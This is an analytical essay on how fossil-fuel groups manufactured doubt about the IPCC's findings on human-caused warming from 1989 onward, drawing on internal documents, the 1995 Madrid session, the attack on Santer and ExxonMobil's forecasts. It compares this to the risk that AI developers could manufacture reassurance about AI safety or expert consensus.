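# Manufactured Doubt in Climate Science and the Risk of Manufactured Reassurance About AI Safety

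## The climate findings, and what manufactured doubt and reassurance mean

Manufactured doubt is a deliberate effort to make a scientific finding look less certain than the evidence warrants, to delay action. In a long and well-documented case, fossil-fuel companies and their trade associations worked from 1989 to make governments and the public doubt the finding that human activity is warming the Earth. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems ("developers") may come to have the opposite interest. If governments allow a system only once experts agree that it is safe, a developer gains by making experts seem closer to agreement than they are.

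To judge whether doubt or reassurance is excessive, we have to know what the evidence warranted at the time. For climate change, the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) provide an unusually good record of this.

### The IPCC and its reports

Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. The panel assesses what other scientists have published and, as the University of Reading notes in its outline of the 2007 report, does no new research. It has three working groups, and the relevant one here, Working Group I, covers the physical science. For the 2001 report, that group had 122 lead authors, 515 contributing authors and 337 expert reviewers (Albritton, Allen and colleagues, 2001, *Summary for Policymakers*).

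Experts and governments comment on successive drafts, the authors have to answer, and the panel publishes the exchanges. In the IPCC's *Second Order Draft Review Comments and Responses* for the 2021 chapter on human influence, the authors took up a paper that a Canadian reviewer had pointed out. They turned down an Iranian reviewer's request for material on social and cultural conditions, saying that adaptation belonged to another working group.

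The IPCC process ends with two kinds of official consent, which *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) distinguishes. Governments "approve" the short Summary for Policymakers word by word, with some of the lead authors in the room, but only "accept" the long chapters behind it, trusting that the authors drafted and revised them properly. The summary gets closer attention because few people outside the field read a report of more than 2,000 pages, and journalists and politicians work from the short version. In 2021, the line-by-line approval session took two weeks and was held online for the first time (Carbon Brief, *In-depth Q&A*, 2021).

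Oil-exporting states take part in these sessions, and some of them pressed for weaker wording at the 1995 session in Madrid, which Houghton co-chaired. The panel also has rules on its authors' conflicts of interest. Statements approved under these conditions are unlikely to be the boldest reading of the evidence, so the summaries are a fairly safe guide to what a careful person could have believed in a given year.

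### Detection and attribution

The central finding has two parts, detection and attribution. Detection means showing that the climate has changed by more than expected from natural variability, without establishing the cause. Natural variability covers both fluctuations inside the climate system, such as El Niño, and outside influences, such as volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. Attribution means showing how much of the change is due to which cause, including by testing rival explanations. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 1995 defined both terms in much this way.

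The usual method looks for "fingerprints". Eyring, Gillett and colleagues (2021), in *Human Influence on the Climate System*, describe it as a regression, which in simplified form is

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Here y is the observed change across space and time. Each x is the pattern that climate models produce in response to a single influence, such as greenhouse gases or the sun, and ε is the climate's internal fluctuations. Researchers estimate each β, the factor that scales a modelled pattern to fit the observations. If the confidence interval for a β lies above 0, they have detected that influence. If it also includes 1, the modelled response is about the right size, and they can attribute part of the change to that influence.

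Researchers using this method estimate natural fluctuation largely from models, and if the estimate is too small, they can "detect" a signal that is not there. They therefore check the modelled fluctuations against the part of the observed record that the fingerprints leave unexplained.

The pattern of warming matters as much as the total amount. Human influence warms the lower atmosphere and cools the stratosphere above it, and in 1995 the panel judged this vertical pattern inconsistent with the effects of the sun or volcanoes. *Frequently Asked Questions*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, explains for lay readers that climate models reproduce the observed warming only when they include human causes as well as natural ones. Eyring and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019 was 1.07°C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. Observed warming was almost the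 same, at 1.06°C. The sun and volcanoes contributed between −0.1 and +0.1°C.

### Six statements in thirty-one years

The IPCC's first *Policymakers Summary*, published in 1990, stated with certainty that emissions were raising the concentration of greenhouse gases and that this would warm the surface. But the panel could not yet detect the effect in the thermometer record. The world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century, which fitted the models but was also about the size of natural variability. The warming could be largely natural, or natural cooling could be hiding a larger human effect.

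Five years later, the panel made its first positive finding, that there was a "discernible" human influence on the climate. Edwards and Schneider point out that caveats make up three-quarters of the paragraph containing this finding, and they take it to mean that human activity was more likely than not a significant cause. From 2001, the panel attached fixed probabilities to its verbal terms for likelihood. The IPCC (2007) compared its new conclusion with the 2001 one to show the advance, and Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021) dropped the probability from the main finding in *Summary for Policymakers*.

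| Year | Main statement on human influence | Probability attached to the term |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unequivocal detection "not likely for a decade or more" | None |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases *likely* caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | 66–90% |
| 2007 | Human-made greenhouse gases *very likely* caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Above 90% |
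| 2013 | Human influence *extremely likely* caused more than half of the warming from 1951 to 2010 | 95–100% |
| 2021 | "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | None; stated as fact |

The percentages in the last column don't form a single trend, because the statements they accompany make different claims. The 2001 and 2007 statements are about whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming, while the 2013 statement concerns human influence as a whole. The 2021 statement is made with more certainty than the others, but it claims only that people have warmed the planet. The size of their contribution comes from the separate estimate of 1.07°C. All the percentages express the authors' judgement rather than measured frequencies.

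Readers also tend to misinterpret these terms. Chen, Rojas and colleagues, in *Framing, Context and Methods*, cite a survey with 10,792 responses from 24 countries in which people misread the scale even though they saw the panel's guidance. They took the high-probability terms to mean something less probable than intended, and the low-probability terms to mean something more probable. So even before anyone tries to cast doubt on a finding, the public takes "very likely" to mean something less probable than the panel does.

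### Honest scepticism and honest optimism

The dates in the table help considerably in distinguishing manufactured doubt from ordinary doubt. Someone who said in 1991 that scientists had not yet clearly detected human-caused warming was repeating the panel's own view, but presenting the same claim as the state of the science in 2014 contradicted an assessment that put the probability of a mainly human cause at 95% or more.

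An honest sceptic keeps doubt in proportion to the evidence and can usually name the observation that would remove it. Climate science left plenty of room for this kind of doubt. In 2001 Albritton and colleagues reported that satellites and weather balloons showed the lowest eight kilometres of the atmosphere warming by 0.05°C per decade since 1979, against 0.15°C at the surface. The difference was statistically significant and they could not fully explain it, so scientists were right to press the point that year. Another honest worry was that the fingerprint method relied on assumptions about natural fluctuation. Eyring and colleagues describe how a team reran the analysis in 2014 with different assumptions. The earlier conclusions about global temperature still held, though the team also recommended a wider variety of tests.

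Scepticism of this kind changes when the questions are answered. Benjamin Santer, a climate scientist who worked on all six of the panel's physical-science reports, wrote in The Hill that the 1990 verdict had amounted to "not proven" and that a very different one had replaced it by 2021. The panel still reports its unsolved problems. In the 2021 report, Eyring and colleagues acknowledge, with medium confidence, that most models show the upper tropical troposphere warming too fast. People who manufacture doubt can cite the same problems. They differ from honest sceptics in what they leave out, in whether they keep raising an objection after it has been refuted, and in their purpose, which is delay. Purpose is the hardest of these to establish because it seldom shows in what they publish.

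The reverse effort has no established name. Here, *manufactured reassurance* means an effort to make a product look safer, or experts more agreed on its safety, than the evidence warrants. Reassurance is manufactured only if someone has arranged the evidence, or the choice of experts, so that outsiders see more safety or agreement than there is. An engineer who expects a new system to behave well, and who publishes both the good and the bad test results, is an honest optimist even if the system later does harm.

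A company can manufacture reassurance about whether experts agree, as well as about whether AI is safe, and the first is perhaps easier to overlook. It can produce that agreement without falsifying any results, because having a say in who counts as an expert can be enough.

### Who gains from which

Manufactured doubt and manufactured reassurance are both used to keep a product on the market or to get it there. Which strategy works better depends on how the law treats a product while nobody is sure whether it is harmful.

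Suppose, for illustration, that a government will withdraw a permitted product only if its advisers put the probability of serious harm above 90%, and will admit a banned product only if they put it below 5%. If the advisers settle on 40%, neither product's status changes. The maker of the permitted product mainly needs to keep the estimate from rising, and a visible dispute among scientists will usually do that. The same dispute works against the maker of the banned product, who needs the estimate to fall below 5% and the advisers to be seen to agree on it.

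Chen and colleagues describe a related choice that scientists face between methods that risk false alarms and methods that risk missed warnings. Researchers may choose based on which error they think is worse. Lawmakers make a similar choice for everyone when they set a default rule. Allowing an activity until it is proven harmful means accepting more missed warnings, while banning it until it is proven safe means accepting more false alarms.

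Greenhouse gases fell under the permissive rule. Edwards and Schneider recount that from the Reagan administration onwards, US officials cited scientific uncertainty to justify accepting only voluntary emissions targets and more research. In July 1996 Under-Secretary of State Tim Wirth announced that the country would now support a binding target, and quoted the panel's new report at length. Edwards and Schneider concede that nobody can know exactly how far the report caused the change. But as long as uncertainty was the official reason for not acting, anyone selling coal or oil had a financial interest in maintaining it.

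In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, made a concrete proposal for the opposite rule. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would greatly exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until the public strongly supports going ahead and a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers will do so safely and keep the technology under control. The institute has counted 71,390 signatures. The signatories include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In the organisers' own polling, which Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64% of respondents agreed and 5% favoured the status quo.

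Under such a prohibition, a developer would need a consensus and would gain nothing from an ongoing controversy. But the signatories do not specify which experts count, how broad the consensus must be, or who declares that the condition has been met. The IPCC has authors, reviewers and a plenary for that purpose, and it still took 31 years to move from "not likely for a decade" to "unequivocal". Its question was also easier, because climate scientists were explaining warming that instruments had recorded, while experts on superintelligence would have to vouch for the future behaviour of something that does not yet exist. Without a procedure for finding out what the experts think, whoever counts their views has a large influence on the result.

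The rule in force does not fully determine which strategy a developer will use. The Statement is a petition and binds nobody, and a developer that faces no ban is in roughly the same position as the oil companies were and benefits from doubt about harm. The same developer may also want reassurance, to calm customers or to keep a ban from passing. Once a prohibition is in force, a rival or a campaigner who wants it to last can also gain by manufacturing doubt about a sound finding of safety.

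### One sentence, two uses

The sentence "no evidence of harm has been found" can be used to create doubt or to reassure, even when it is true. An oil company can use it to persuade a government considering emissions limits that the need to act is still unsettled, while a developer can use it to persuade a government considering lifting a ban that caution is no longer needed.

How much a clean result should count depends on how hard people looked for harm and what methods they used. If a test would catch a real harm with probability q and never raises a false alarm, a clean result multiplies the odds of harm by 1 − q. If the probability of harm starts at 50%, a clean result lowers it to about 9% when the test catches nine harms in ten, but only to about 47% when it catches one in ten.

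The IPCC itself wrote a sentence of this type in 1990, when it found "no firm evidence that climate has become more variable" over recent decades. It immediately added that hot spells would most likely become more frequent as the average temperature rose. A company could have quoted the finding accurately and left out the forecast. In 1995 the IPCC said the data were inadequate to show whether variability or weather extremes had changed consistently around the world. By 2021 Eyring and colleagues considered it virtually certain that human-made greenhouse gases were the main driver of the observed changes in hot and cold extremes worldwide.

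## Internal documents: how fossil-fuel groups attacked the finding of human influence

The charge that fossil-fuel groups manufactured doubt rests largely on their own budgets, poll reports, committee memos and draft plans. Insiders leaked some of these at the time, and others came out through lawsuits, tax filings and freedom-of-information requests. They are useful evidence of the groups' aims because people tend to speak more openly to colleagues than to the public.

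### The coal industry's trial campaign of 1991

In early 1991, American electric utilities and coal companies set up the Information Council for the Environment to test advertising about global warming. Its stated strategy was to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". Its president was Gale Klappa of the Southern Company, a utility, and its vice-president was Frederick Palmer of the Western Fuels Association, a group of coal and power companies. Critics later compiled the council's papers in a dossier called *Distorting the Debate*.

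Before paying for a national campaign, the organisers wanted to test whether advertising could shift opinion. They looked for towns that got most of their electricity from coal, had a member of Congress on one of two powerful House committees, and were small enough for advertising to be cheap. They budgeted $510,000 for tests in Chattanooga, Fargo and Flagstaff. By May, Bowling Green, Kentucky, had replaced Chattanooga. In each town, pollsters were to interview 500 people before the advertisements ran and 500 afterwards.

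In the opening poll, people trusted technical experts most, environmental activists nearly as much, and industry spokesmen less. Respondents thought the name "Information Council for the Environment" belonged to a technical body, and grouped it with federal environmental officials and scientists. Few knew of any climate scientist. 92% could not rate Stephen Schneider, a prominent climatologist, while 13% could not rate their local electric company. The pollsters advised the council to put forward an "approachable" technical expert. They also identified the people most open to the message, among them "older, less-educated males" who did not usually look for information.

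The scientists Robert Balling, Sherwood Idso and Patrick Michaels advised the council. *Energy Companies Try the 'Tobacco Approach' to Evidence of Global Warming* (Helvarg, 1996) reported that, by their own account, the three had received close to a million dollars from coal and oil interests for their work against the scientific consensus.

In one of the advertisements, the council asked why Minneapolis was getting colder if the earth was getting warmer. The dossier also contains notes on what Minnesota climatologists said about the local record. 1990 had been the city's fourth-warmest year, and the state climatologist commented that "it certainly did not show cooling". The notes refute the advertisement, but because they have no date or author, they don't prove that the council knew the advertisement was false when it ran.

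Western Fuels ended the campaign after six months. Ivan Brandon, the public-relations executive in charge, told Helvarg that the issue was too complicated for such simple advertisements, and that the sponsors had decided to concentrate on "what our contrarian scientists were saying". Western Fuels went on to fund a newsletter edited by Michaels and a $250,000 video on the benefits of carbon dioxide for plants. In public, however, Palmer praised a test of "a factual, science-based public information campaign", probably the same advertising campaign, in the company report summarised in Climate Files' *1991 Western Fuels Association Annual Report*.

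In 1991 it was still reasonable to doubt that human influence on the climate had been detected. But the IPCC was already certain that emissions would warm the surface, and the council's advertisements compared that prediction to Chicken Little's claim that the sky was falling. The council also chose its words, its speakers and even its name for their effect on audiences. Advertisers commonly work this way, but it is a poor way to keep doubt in proportion to the evidence.

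### The Global Climate Coalition

In 1989 companies and trade associations had founded a larger and longer-lasting organisation, the Global Climate Coalition (GCC), in the offices of the National Association of Manufacturers in Washington. It operated until 2002. The Climate Investigations Center, a research group critical of the industry, compiled the fullest account of it, *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), from the coalition's own papers. Founding members included the oil companies Shell and Texaco, the coal producer Peabody, the Southern Company, and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association. By 1991 the GCC had 54 members, 31 of them at board level, according to a trade-press article listed in Climate Files' *ICE Campaign 1991*.

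The coalition collected about $1 million in dues between July 1994 and December 1995, and about $3 million in the tax years 1996 and 1997. This means its yearly income from dues a little more than doubled. The Climate Investigations Center calls the increase a tripling, but that compares an 18-month total with a two-year total. Dues rose as governments moved towards binding limits on emissions.

From 1994 to 1996, 30% of the Global Climate Coalition's committee spending went to an "IPCC Tracker" budget, which paid for company scientists to attend IPCC meetings, comment on the panel's work and write summaries for members. This budget reached $78,000 in 1996. The coalition budgeted much more for persuasion. Its *Communications Program* (1995) gives a budget of $630,000 for the fifteen months to December 1995, with contributions from the API, the mining and railway associations and others.

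The IPCC invites outside organisations to comment on its drafts, and industry employs people who know the subject, so it was not improper in itself for the coalition to review them. The papers show how it went about this. Porter Womeldorff, a utility executive who co-chaired the coalition's science committee, listed topics that were sources of uncertainty and arranged for members to write about each. The list covered climate models, sea level, the sun, carbon dioxide and the temperature record, and these remained the coalition's themes for the next five years. On one draft memo about language for future IPCC reports, someone wrote by hand that a phrase about political inequity in vulnerable regions "should be deleted". The Climate Investigations Center treats the note as a sign of bad faith, though reviewers of all kinds ask for deletions.

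The GCC also worked through other organisations. At the UN climate conference in Geneva in July 1996, 45 delegates had ties to the coalition, and 17 of them registered under the names of eight other organisations. Afterwards they met to compare notes and draft language for the IPCC. A government delegate who heard the same objection from several bodies could easily have mistaken it for independent agreement. In 1997 the coalition paid the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, for a report on climate and human health. The group published a report on that subject the same year and disclosed no corporate funding. The Climate Investigations Center did not find the commissioned report in the coalition's papers, so the published report is probably, but not certainly, the one the coalition paid for.

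Nine corporations left the coalition between 1996 and 2000, five of them oil companies. BP left first, saying that the time to consider policy was not when the link between greenhouse gases and climate change was "conclusively proven" but when "the possibility cannot be discounted". In effect, BP had stopped asking for the standard of proof that the coalition's strategy depended on. When Ford left in 1999, the coalition blamed "a campaign of misinformation by fringe environmental groups".

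### The science primer of 1995

At the end of 1995 Lenny Bernstein, a staff scientist at Mobil and co-chair of the coalition's science committee, drafted a primer on climate science for its members. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* quotes his statement that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect, and of the potential impact of human emissions on the climate, is "well established and cannot be denied". The primer became public through litigation between car dealers and California's regulators, and the New York Times covered it in 2009.

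Bernstein then reviewed the "contrarian theories", the rival explanations offered by scientists such as Michaels and Richard Lindzen, and found them unconvincing. The committee removed that section and approved a version concluding that claims of a significant human impact already under way "seem unsubstantiated", given the limits of the studies behind them. In its public bulletin the same month, the coalition cited some of the scientists whose theories Bernstein had rejected and told readers that "no credible scientific evidence exists" that human activity had changed the climate. The coalition was still promoting such theories in 1999.

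In the primer, Bernstein accepted the greenhouse effect and the *potential* for harm. People often cite this as an admission that human-caused warming was real, but that goes further than the text. One could accept both points without accepting that human-caused warming had already been detected, and in December 1995 a careful reader could still hold that the evidence for detection was thin. The approved version is therefore compatible with the sentence about what "cannot be denied".

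The treatment of the contrarian theories is harder to defend. The coalition's own scientist had examined them and given reasons for rejecting them. The coalition kept those reasons from its members and the public, and continued to use the theories in what it published. The committee's reason for cutting the section can only be inferred.

DeSmog's *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)* compares the primer with a public "backgrounder" in which the coalition called the role of greenhouse gases "not well understood", and infers that the coalition contradicted its own scientists. But the backgrounder dates from the early 1990s, some years before Bernstein wrote the primer. The bulletin of December 1995 is a much fairer comparison because it is closer in date.

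### Madrid, November 1995

The IPCC approved the word "discernible" at a meeting in the last days of November 1995. The meeting was attended by 177 delegates from 96 countries, 28 scientists who represented the authors, and 14 people from environmental or industrial non-governmental organisations. They had three days to agree on the Summary for Policymakers. Houghton wrote the fullest account thirteen years later and, as co-chairman, had a stake in the meeting's reputation.

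The delegates began with the eleven chapters of the full report. Most of the trouble concerned Chapter 8, on detection and attribution. Before the meeting, several governments, including the United States, had noticed that the summary at the front of the chapter did not quite match the conclusions at the back. Many other delegations agreed and asked for revisions, and the delegates accepted the request.

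Progress slowed on the second day. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait led a small group that wanted weaker statements about climate change and more emphasis on uncertainty about its causes. They objected to a sentence about the fingerprint studies that began "More convincing evidence for the attribution of a human effect on climate is emerging". The two delegations asked to replace the opening words with "Some preliminary evidence". Their request had some basis, because the draft of Chapter 8 had used the word "preliminary" about such studies.

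Delegates debated the word "preliminary" for an hour and a half. Everyone who spoke, apart from the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates, thought it understated the evidence in the chapter. The final text began "More convincing recent evidence", with a footnote recording the two countries' dissent. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait later had the footnote withdrawn.

Saudi Arabia also objected that "balance of evidence" was much too strong in the sentence "The balance of evidence suggests human influence on global climate". Here too it could point to an earlier text, the panel's cautious verdict of 1990. For over an hour the delegates tried combinations of "balance", "weight" or "preponderance" of evidence, the verbs "point to", "suggest" or "indicate", and an "appreciable", "detectable" or "measurable" influence. Very late in the debate the British delegate proposed replacing "appreciable" with "discernible",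 and people in the room applauded.

The scientists could not yet reliably quantify the human influence, so "discernible" fit the evidence better than "appreciable", which suggests an influence of some size. "Discernible" means only that people can tell the influence apart from natural variability, which the fingerprint studies had tested. The meeting ended at twenty past midnight, ten minutes before the building was due to close, and Houghton judged the result clearer and more accurate than the draft.

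The extent of industry's role in the Saudi and Kuwaiti objections is less certain. Houghton recalls that the coalition's representatives worked closely with both delegations. Helvarg cites a report in Der Spiegel that Kuwait had at least once submitted changes to IPCC texts in the handwriting of Donald Pearlman, a Washington lawyer who ran another industry group, the Climate Council. Neither account links a company to the two words disputed in Madrid. The pressure took up several hours of the meeting and achieved very little.

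### The attack on Ben Santer

Santer, the climate scientist responsible for Chapter 8, still had to revise it. He consulted his co-authors and made the changes in early December with Houghton's authorisation. He clarified some passages in response to reviewers and removed a "Concluding Summary" at the end, since no other chapter had one and Chapter 8 already had a summary at the front. No outside reviewer read the chapter again, and later that month the full panel accepted the whole report in Rome.

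In the spring of 1996 the GCC sent journalists a memo entitled "The IPCC: Institutionalized 'Scientific Cleansing'", a phrase that recalled the ethnic cleansing of the Bosnian war. The GCC argued that the changes to Chapter 8 raised "very serious questions" about the panel's scientific integrity. The trade paper Energy Daily reported the allegations on 22 May. On 12 June, a few weeks before the Geneva conference, the Wall Street Journal published "A Major Deception on Global Warming", an article by Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Seitz wrote that he had "never witnessed a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He quoted sentences that Santer had deleted, and argued that their removal hid the scepticism of many scientists. He had not attended the meetings, or asked Santer or the IPCC about the changes before he published.

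The IPCC's leaders answered both the procedural and the scientific charges. Bert Bolin, its chairman, wrote with Houghton and his co-chairman Luiz Gylvan Meira Filho that Seitz had mistaken the October draft for the approved version. The Madrid meeting had accepted the chapter on condition that its authors revise it to reflect the discussion. The three men quoted the US government, which had written in its review it was essential that "the chapters not be finalized" before the meeting ended. Santer and 40 other scientists added that about 20% of the published chapter dealt with uncertainties, and that it kept the October draft's main conclusion that the results "point towards a human influence on climate".

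The Wall Street Journal printed Santer's letter with small changes but without the names of the 40 co-signatories. It cut more than half of the letter from the IPCC's leaders, including their explanation of the review process that Seitz had attacked. The American Meteorological Society and the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a consortium of research universities, published the letters with the cuts marked, alongside UCAR's *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996). The two organizations complained of a "concerted and systematic effort" to discredit the science through the media instead of scientific journals.

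Both sides somewhat overstated their case about the IPCC's rules. Santer and his colleagues wrote that the rules *required* the changes. Edwards and Schneider found that the rules obliged authors to respond to comments, but neither allowed nor prohibited changes after a chapter's formal acceptance. The critics' reading was therefore "not completely implausible", though Edwards and Schneider thought it was mainly a smokescreen. Schneider was not neutral, since he had taken part in the drafting and publicly supported Santer. Still, the evidence favours his and Edwards's judgement. None of the 96 governments represented in Madrid, which Santer had supposedly deceived, took up the complaint.

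An editorial in the journal Nature rejected the coalition's analysis as politically motivated and generally false, but allowed that the revisions might have produced "a subtle shift" in favour of the report's conclusions. A reader could reasonably ask for clearer rules on when a chapter is final, and the panel later tightened its procedures. But Seitz and the GCC had no evidence that Santer had acted against the wishes of the meeting, which they would have needed to show fraud.

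In October 1996, three months after the open letter, the coalition's chairman, William O'Keefe, was still writing to the UN about the report, although the coalition had already received an answer. The coalition wanted the chapter republished, and in its correspondence with Santer it cited the US government's reliance on the chapter for its "recent shift in policy" towards a cap on emissions. These letters, held in Climate Files' *1996 GCC "The IPCC" Memo*, directly connect the complaint about procedure to the policy that the coalition's members wanted to prevent. Santer spent most of the summer answering accusations, which he said had kept him from research.

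### The plan of April 1998

In December 1997 governments agreed in Kyoto on a treaty to cut greenhouse-gas emissions. The following April about a dozen people met at a workshop and drafted a plan to keep the United States out of the treaty. They came from the American Petroleum Institute (API), Exxon, Chevron, the Southern Company, a public-relations firm and several conservative and free-market organisations. Joe Walker of the API circulated the draft, and it leaked the same month, according to Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan*.

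The group argued that opponents of the treaty had relied on its cost, which made the United States look selfish. In its draft, the group wrote that "Industry and its partners ceded the science" and fought on economics. It believed that attacking the science would put American negotiators in a stronger moral position. A survey of 1,100 "informed Americans" had encouraged the group. After being told that some scientists saw too little evidence of human-caused change, 58% said they were more likely to oppose the treaty. The survey measured their immediate reaction to that statement, which is little evidence of what they would believe a month later.

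Walker (1998), in *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan*, listed the conditions under which "victory will be achieved". Ordinary citizens and the media would have to recognise uncertainties in climate science, and this recognition would have to become "part of the 'conventional wisdom'". Industry leaders would also have to recognise the uncertainties, which would make them better advocates. Those who promoted the treaty on the basis of existing science would have to appear "out of touch with reality".

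The group proposed three programmes:

| Programme | Main steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| National media relations | Recruit and train five scientists new to the debate; brief science writers in the top 20 media markets; supply opinion articles and radio guests | $600,000, plus advertising |
| Global Climate Science Data Center | Found a non-profit body with up to 20 scientists on its advisory board; brief Congress and the press; fund research, including a critique of the IPCC | $5 million over at least two years |
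| Direct outreach and education | Brief members of Congress and state officials; send materials to teachers and schools | $300,000 |

The data centre was the most ambitious part. Walker's group wanted it to be "a sound scientific alternative to the IPCC", but its first staff would be on loan from companies and associations with a major interest in the issue. The staff needed to know where individual senators and "key climate scientists" stood on climate. The centre would build relationships with all major scientists "whose research in this field supports our position". Unlike the IPCC's authors, its founders had decided on their conclusion before anyone assessed the research.

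Walker's group wanted the five scientists to be people without "a long history of visibility" in the debate, so that the dissenters would seem more numerous than the few already familiar to reporters. The group called the five "independent" but planned to identify, recruit and train them itself.

To track progress, the group suggested counting the share of articles that raised questions about climate science, the number of radio appearances by doubting scientists, and the numbers of teachers, students and members of Congress it had reached. These were all measures of publicity and could not have shown whether the uncertainty the sponsors were advertising had grown or shrunk. The data centre was to watch for new research "pro and con", but only as an early warning, and the draft did not provide for changing the message if the evidence went against it.

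The plan is weaker evidence about whether the group was sincere. It stated that "most true climate scientists" believed the science did not support the treaty, and some in the group may well have thought so. There were real uncertainties in 1998, and the IPCC devoted many pages to them. But the plan went further and stated that nobody knew for sure whether the climate was changing at all, although the IPCC had reported a century of measured warming. Some participants had reason to know better. Robert Gehri of the Southern Company had sat on the GCC's science committee the year before, and Exxon and the API had members there too. That does not prove that any of these people had read Bernstein's deleted section.

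### The request to replace Robert Watson

In February 2001, a few weeks after George W. Bush took office, ExxonMobil's lobbyist Randy Randol sent the White House a memo on the US government's climate staff and the IPCC. Randol had represented Exxon in the 1998 group. The memo raised the question of whether the United States could have Robert Watson, the atmospheric chemist who chaired the IPCC, replaced. An environmental group obtained the memo under the freedom-of-information law and published it in 2002. That April, with American support, the IPCC's member governments elected Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, to replace Watson.

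The memo proves that ExxonMobil's lobbyist raised the removal of the IPCC's head with the White House, and the outcome matched the request. It doesn't prove that the White House acted because of the memo, or that ExxonMobil brought about the removal. The United States had one vote among many, and developing countries may have preferred a candidate from India for their own reasons.

The memo fits a broader change in the company's conduct. Michael MacCracken, a former head of the US government's climate research office, had worked with Exxon's scientists in the 1970s and 1980s and co-written some of their reports. Inside Climate News (2021), in an article that Congress placed in a hearing record, reported that he was dismayed to see the company turn to stressing uncertainty. He wrote in protest that calling its position out of the mainstream was "a gross understatement".

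### From a plan to its effects

A draft plan shows what its writers wanted, and sometimes what they knew, but not whether anyone carried it out. The evidence of that is stronger for the 1991 campaign than for the 1998 one. For 1991 there are schedules of newspaper advertisements and a timetable of press interviews, and the executive in charge said that the campaign ran and then stopped. The 1998 draft is much less settled. Walker asked colleagues for comments, hoped for a "plan champion" to approach possible funders, and left the final measurements for later. Parts of the draft resemble what industry groups did, but similar activities had been going on for years before anyone wrote it.

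Proof of success is rarer still. Perhaps the most striking example is a 2001 State Department briefing, published by the Climate Investigations Center, that prepared Under Secretary Paula Dobriansky to tell the GCC that the president "rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you". The coalition's representatives had met senior officials at least ten times in 1996 and 1997. But a diplomat's talking points are partly flattery, and "in part" could mean a lot or very little. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries. That vote was based on economics and fairness, and it came nine months before the API's group met to plan its attack on the science.

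The available documents are also a biased sample, because campaigners, journalists and plaintiffs assembled most of the collections while looking for incriminating material. A meeting at which a company decided to say nothing misleading is unlikely to have produced a well-known memo. The documents are therefore good evidence that particular people planned to emphasise doubt, but poor evidence of how common such planning was across the industry. To estimate that, researchers have to compare a company's statements systematically, including its internal forecasts of warming.

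### The companies' replies and the lawsuits

ExxonMobil usually replies that its accusers quote selectively. In the case brought by the Massachusetts attorney general, the state cited a 1980 internal memo on the greenhouse effect to show that the company knew of "dramatic" dangers. Counsel for ExxonMobil objected that the quotation was selective and attached the whole memo for the court to read. The objection is fair in principle, since Bernstein's primer, read in full, supports a weaker conclusion than its most famous sentence suggests. But the company has to substantiate the objection for each document, and the full text of the 1998 plan is more damaging than any extract. The company also disputes that state courts should decide the question. Fortune (2026) quotes its view that "climate policy shouldn't be set through fragmented state‑court actions".

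The courts have not yet settled the matter. State and local governments have been suing oil companies for nine years and have more than two dozen suits pending, but none had reached trial by September 2026, according to Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (2026). On 5 October the US Supreme Court heard a case that may decide whether the suits can go ahead. ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor argue that federal law bars the claims of Boulder, Colorado. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reported that Boulder's lawyer said the case was about deception, not emissions, and that several justices asked whether the Court had jurisdiction before the Colorado courts had finished. That same week, *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reported that Massachusetts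 had filed previously undisclosed papers on the company's internal deliberations. On 2 November an Oregon judge denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss a suit for over $51 billion, according to the plaintiff, Multnomah County (2026). The judge held that the claims centred on the alleged misrepresentations, not the emissions, but did not rule on whether any deception took place, which the county can now try to prove.

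## Measured comparisons: what ExxonMobil knew, what it said, and what doubt did to opinion

Some researchers have tried to avoid selective quotation by collecting every available document of a given kind and tallying the contents. Much of their work concerns ExxonMobil, because Exxon ran a large climate research programme and its papers contain the largest public collection of warming forecasts from any single company.

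### What Exxon's scientists forecast

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), compared the company's projections with the warming that followed. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications for projections that gave both future temperatures and the greenhouse-gas levels they assumed. They found 16 projections in 12 documents: seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed publications from 1985 to 2003. Twelve of the 16 came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academic co-authors. The company scientists took the other four from outside work, including the IPCC's 2001 projection.

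For each projection, the team calculated the forecast warming per decade, from the year of publication to 2019 or to the end of the forecast, and compared it with the thermometer record. They called a projection accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 16 projections passed, or 63%. Because several were high- and low-emission versions of the same graph, the team also counted each graph or table once, and ten of 12 passed, or 83%. The often-quoted range of 63 to 83% therefore comes from counting the results of one test in two ways. In a second test, the team allowed for differences between the gas levels the scientists had assumed and the real ones, and 75% passed with either way of counting.

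The average forecast was 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. Eighteen academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007 averaged 0.19 ± 0.03°C.

A vague forecast passes this kind of test more easily than a precise one, because wide error bars are more likely to cover the truth. The team therefore also calculated a skill score, which is roughly

skill = 1 − E/E₀

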